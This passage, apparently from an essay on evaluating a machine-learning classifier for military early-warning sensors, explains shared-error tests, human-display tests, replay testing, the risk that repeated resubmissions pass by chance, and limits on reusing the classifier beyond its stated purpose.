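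The shared-error test checks whether two sensors provide independent evidence. If each sensor's model gets 1 hard case in 100 wrong, and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about one case in 10,000. In a test of 10,000 hard cases, five or more shared errors would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time, so five would suggest that the models have a common weakness.

Now suppose the classifier passes everything except the display test. Officers catch 400 of the 500 planted errors without the software and 375 with it, a drop from 80 to 75 percent. Allowing for chance, the true drop could be as large as ten points, so the classifier fails. Instead of retraining the model, the company could change the screen so that officers enter their own reading before they see the label, then repeat the test.

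Testing on recorded data removes much of the delay, because a computer might replay 30,000 hourly periods in days instead of years. A new type of sensor has no such archive, so testing its first classifier this way would have to wait until enough data had been recorded.

Repeated attempts create a different problem. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would still pass the false-alarm test about 5 percent of the time. If the company submitted ten retrained versions, each making its own mistakes at random, the chance that at least one would pass by luck is

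1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent.

The test team should therefore record every attempt, use new test data after a failure, and require a longer run without failures from a company that repeatedly returns for testing.

The statement of use also offers a way to handle the argument about authority. If STRATCOM later wanted to use the same classifier to trigger an interceptor, or to put its score in the president's briefing, the file would not cover those uses. The company should be free to say so in writing and refuse to sign, without being punished. The government could then run the missing tests itself, and if it went ahead without the company's support, a named official would have to sign instead.
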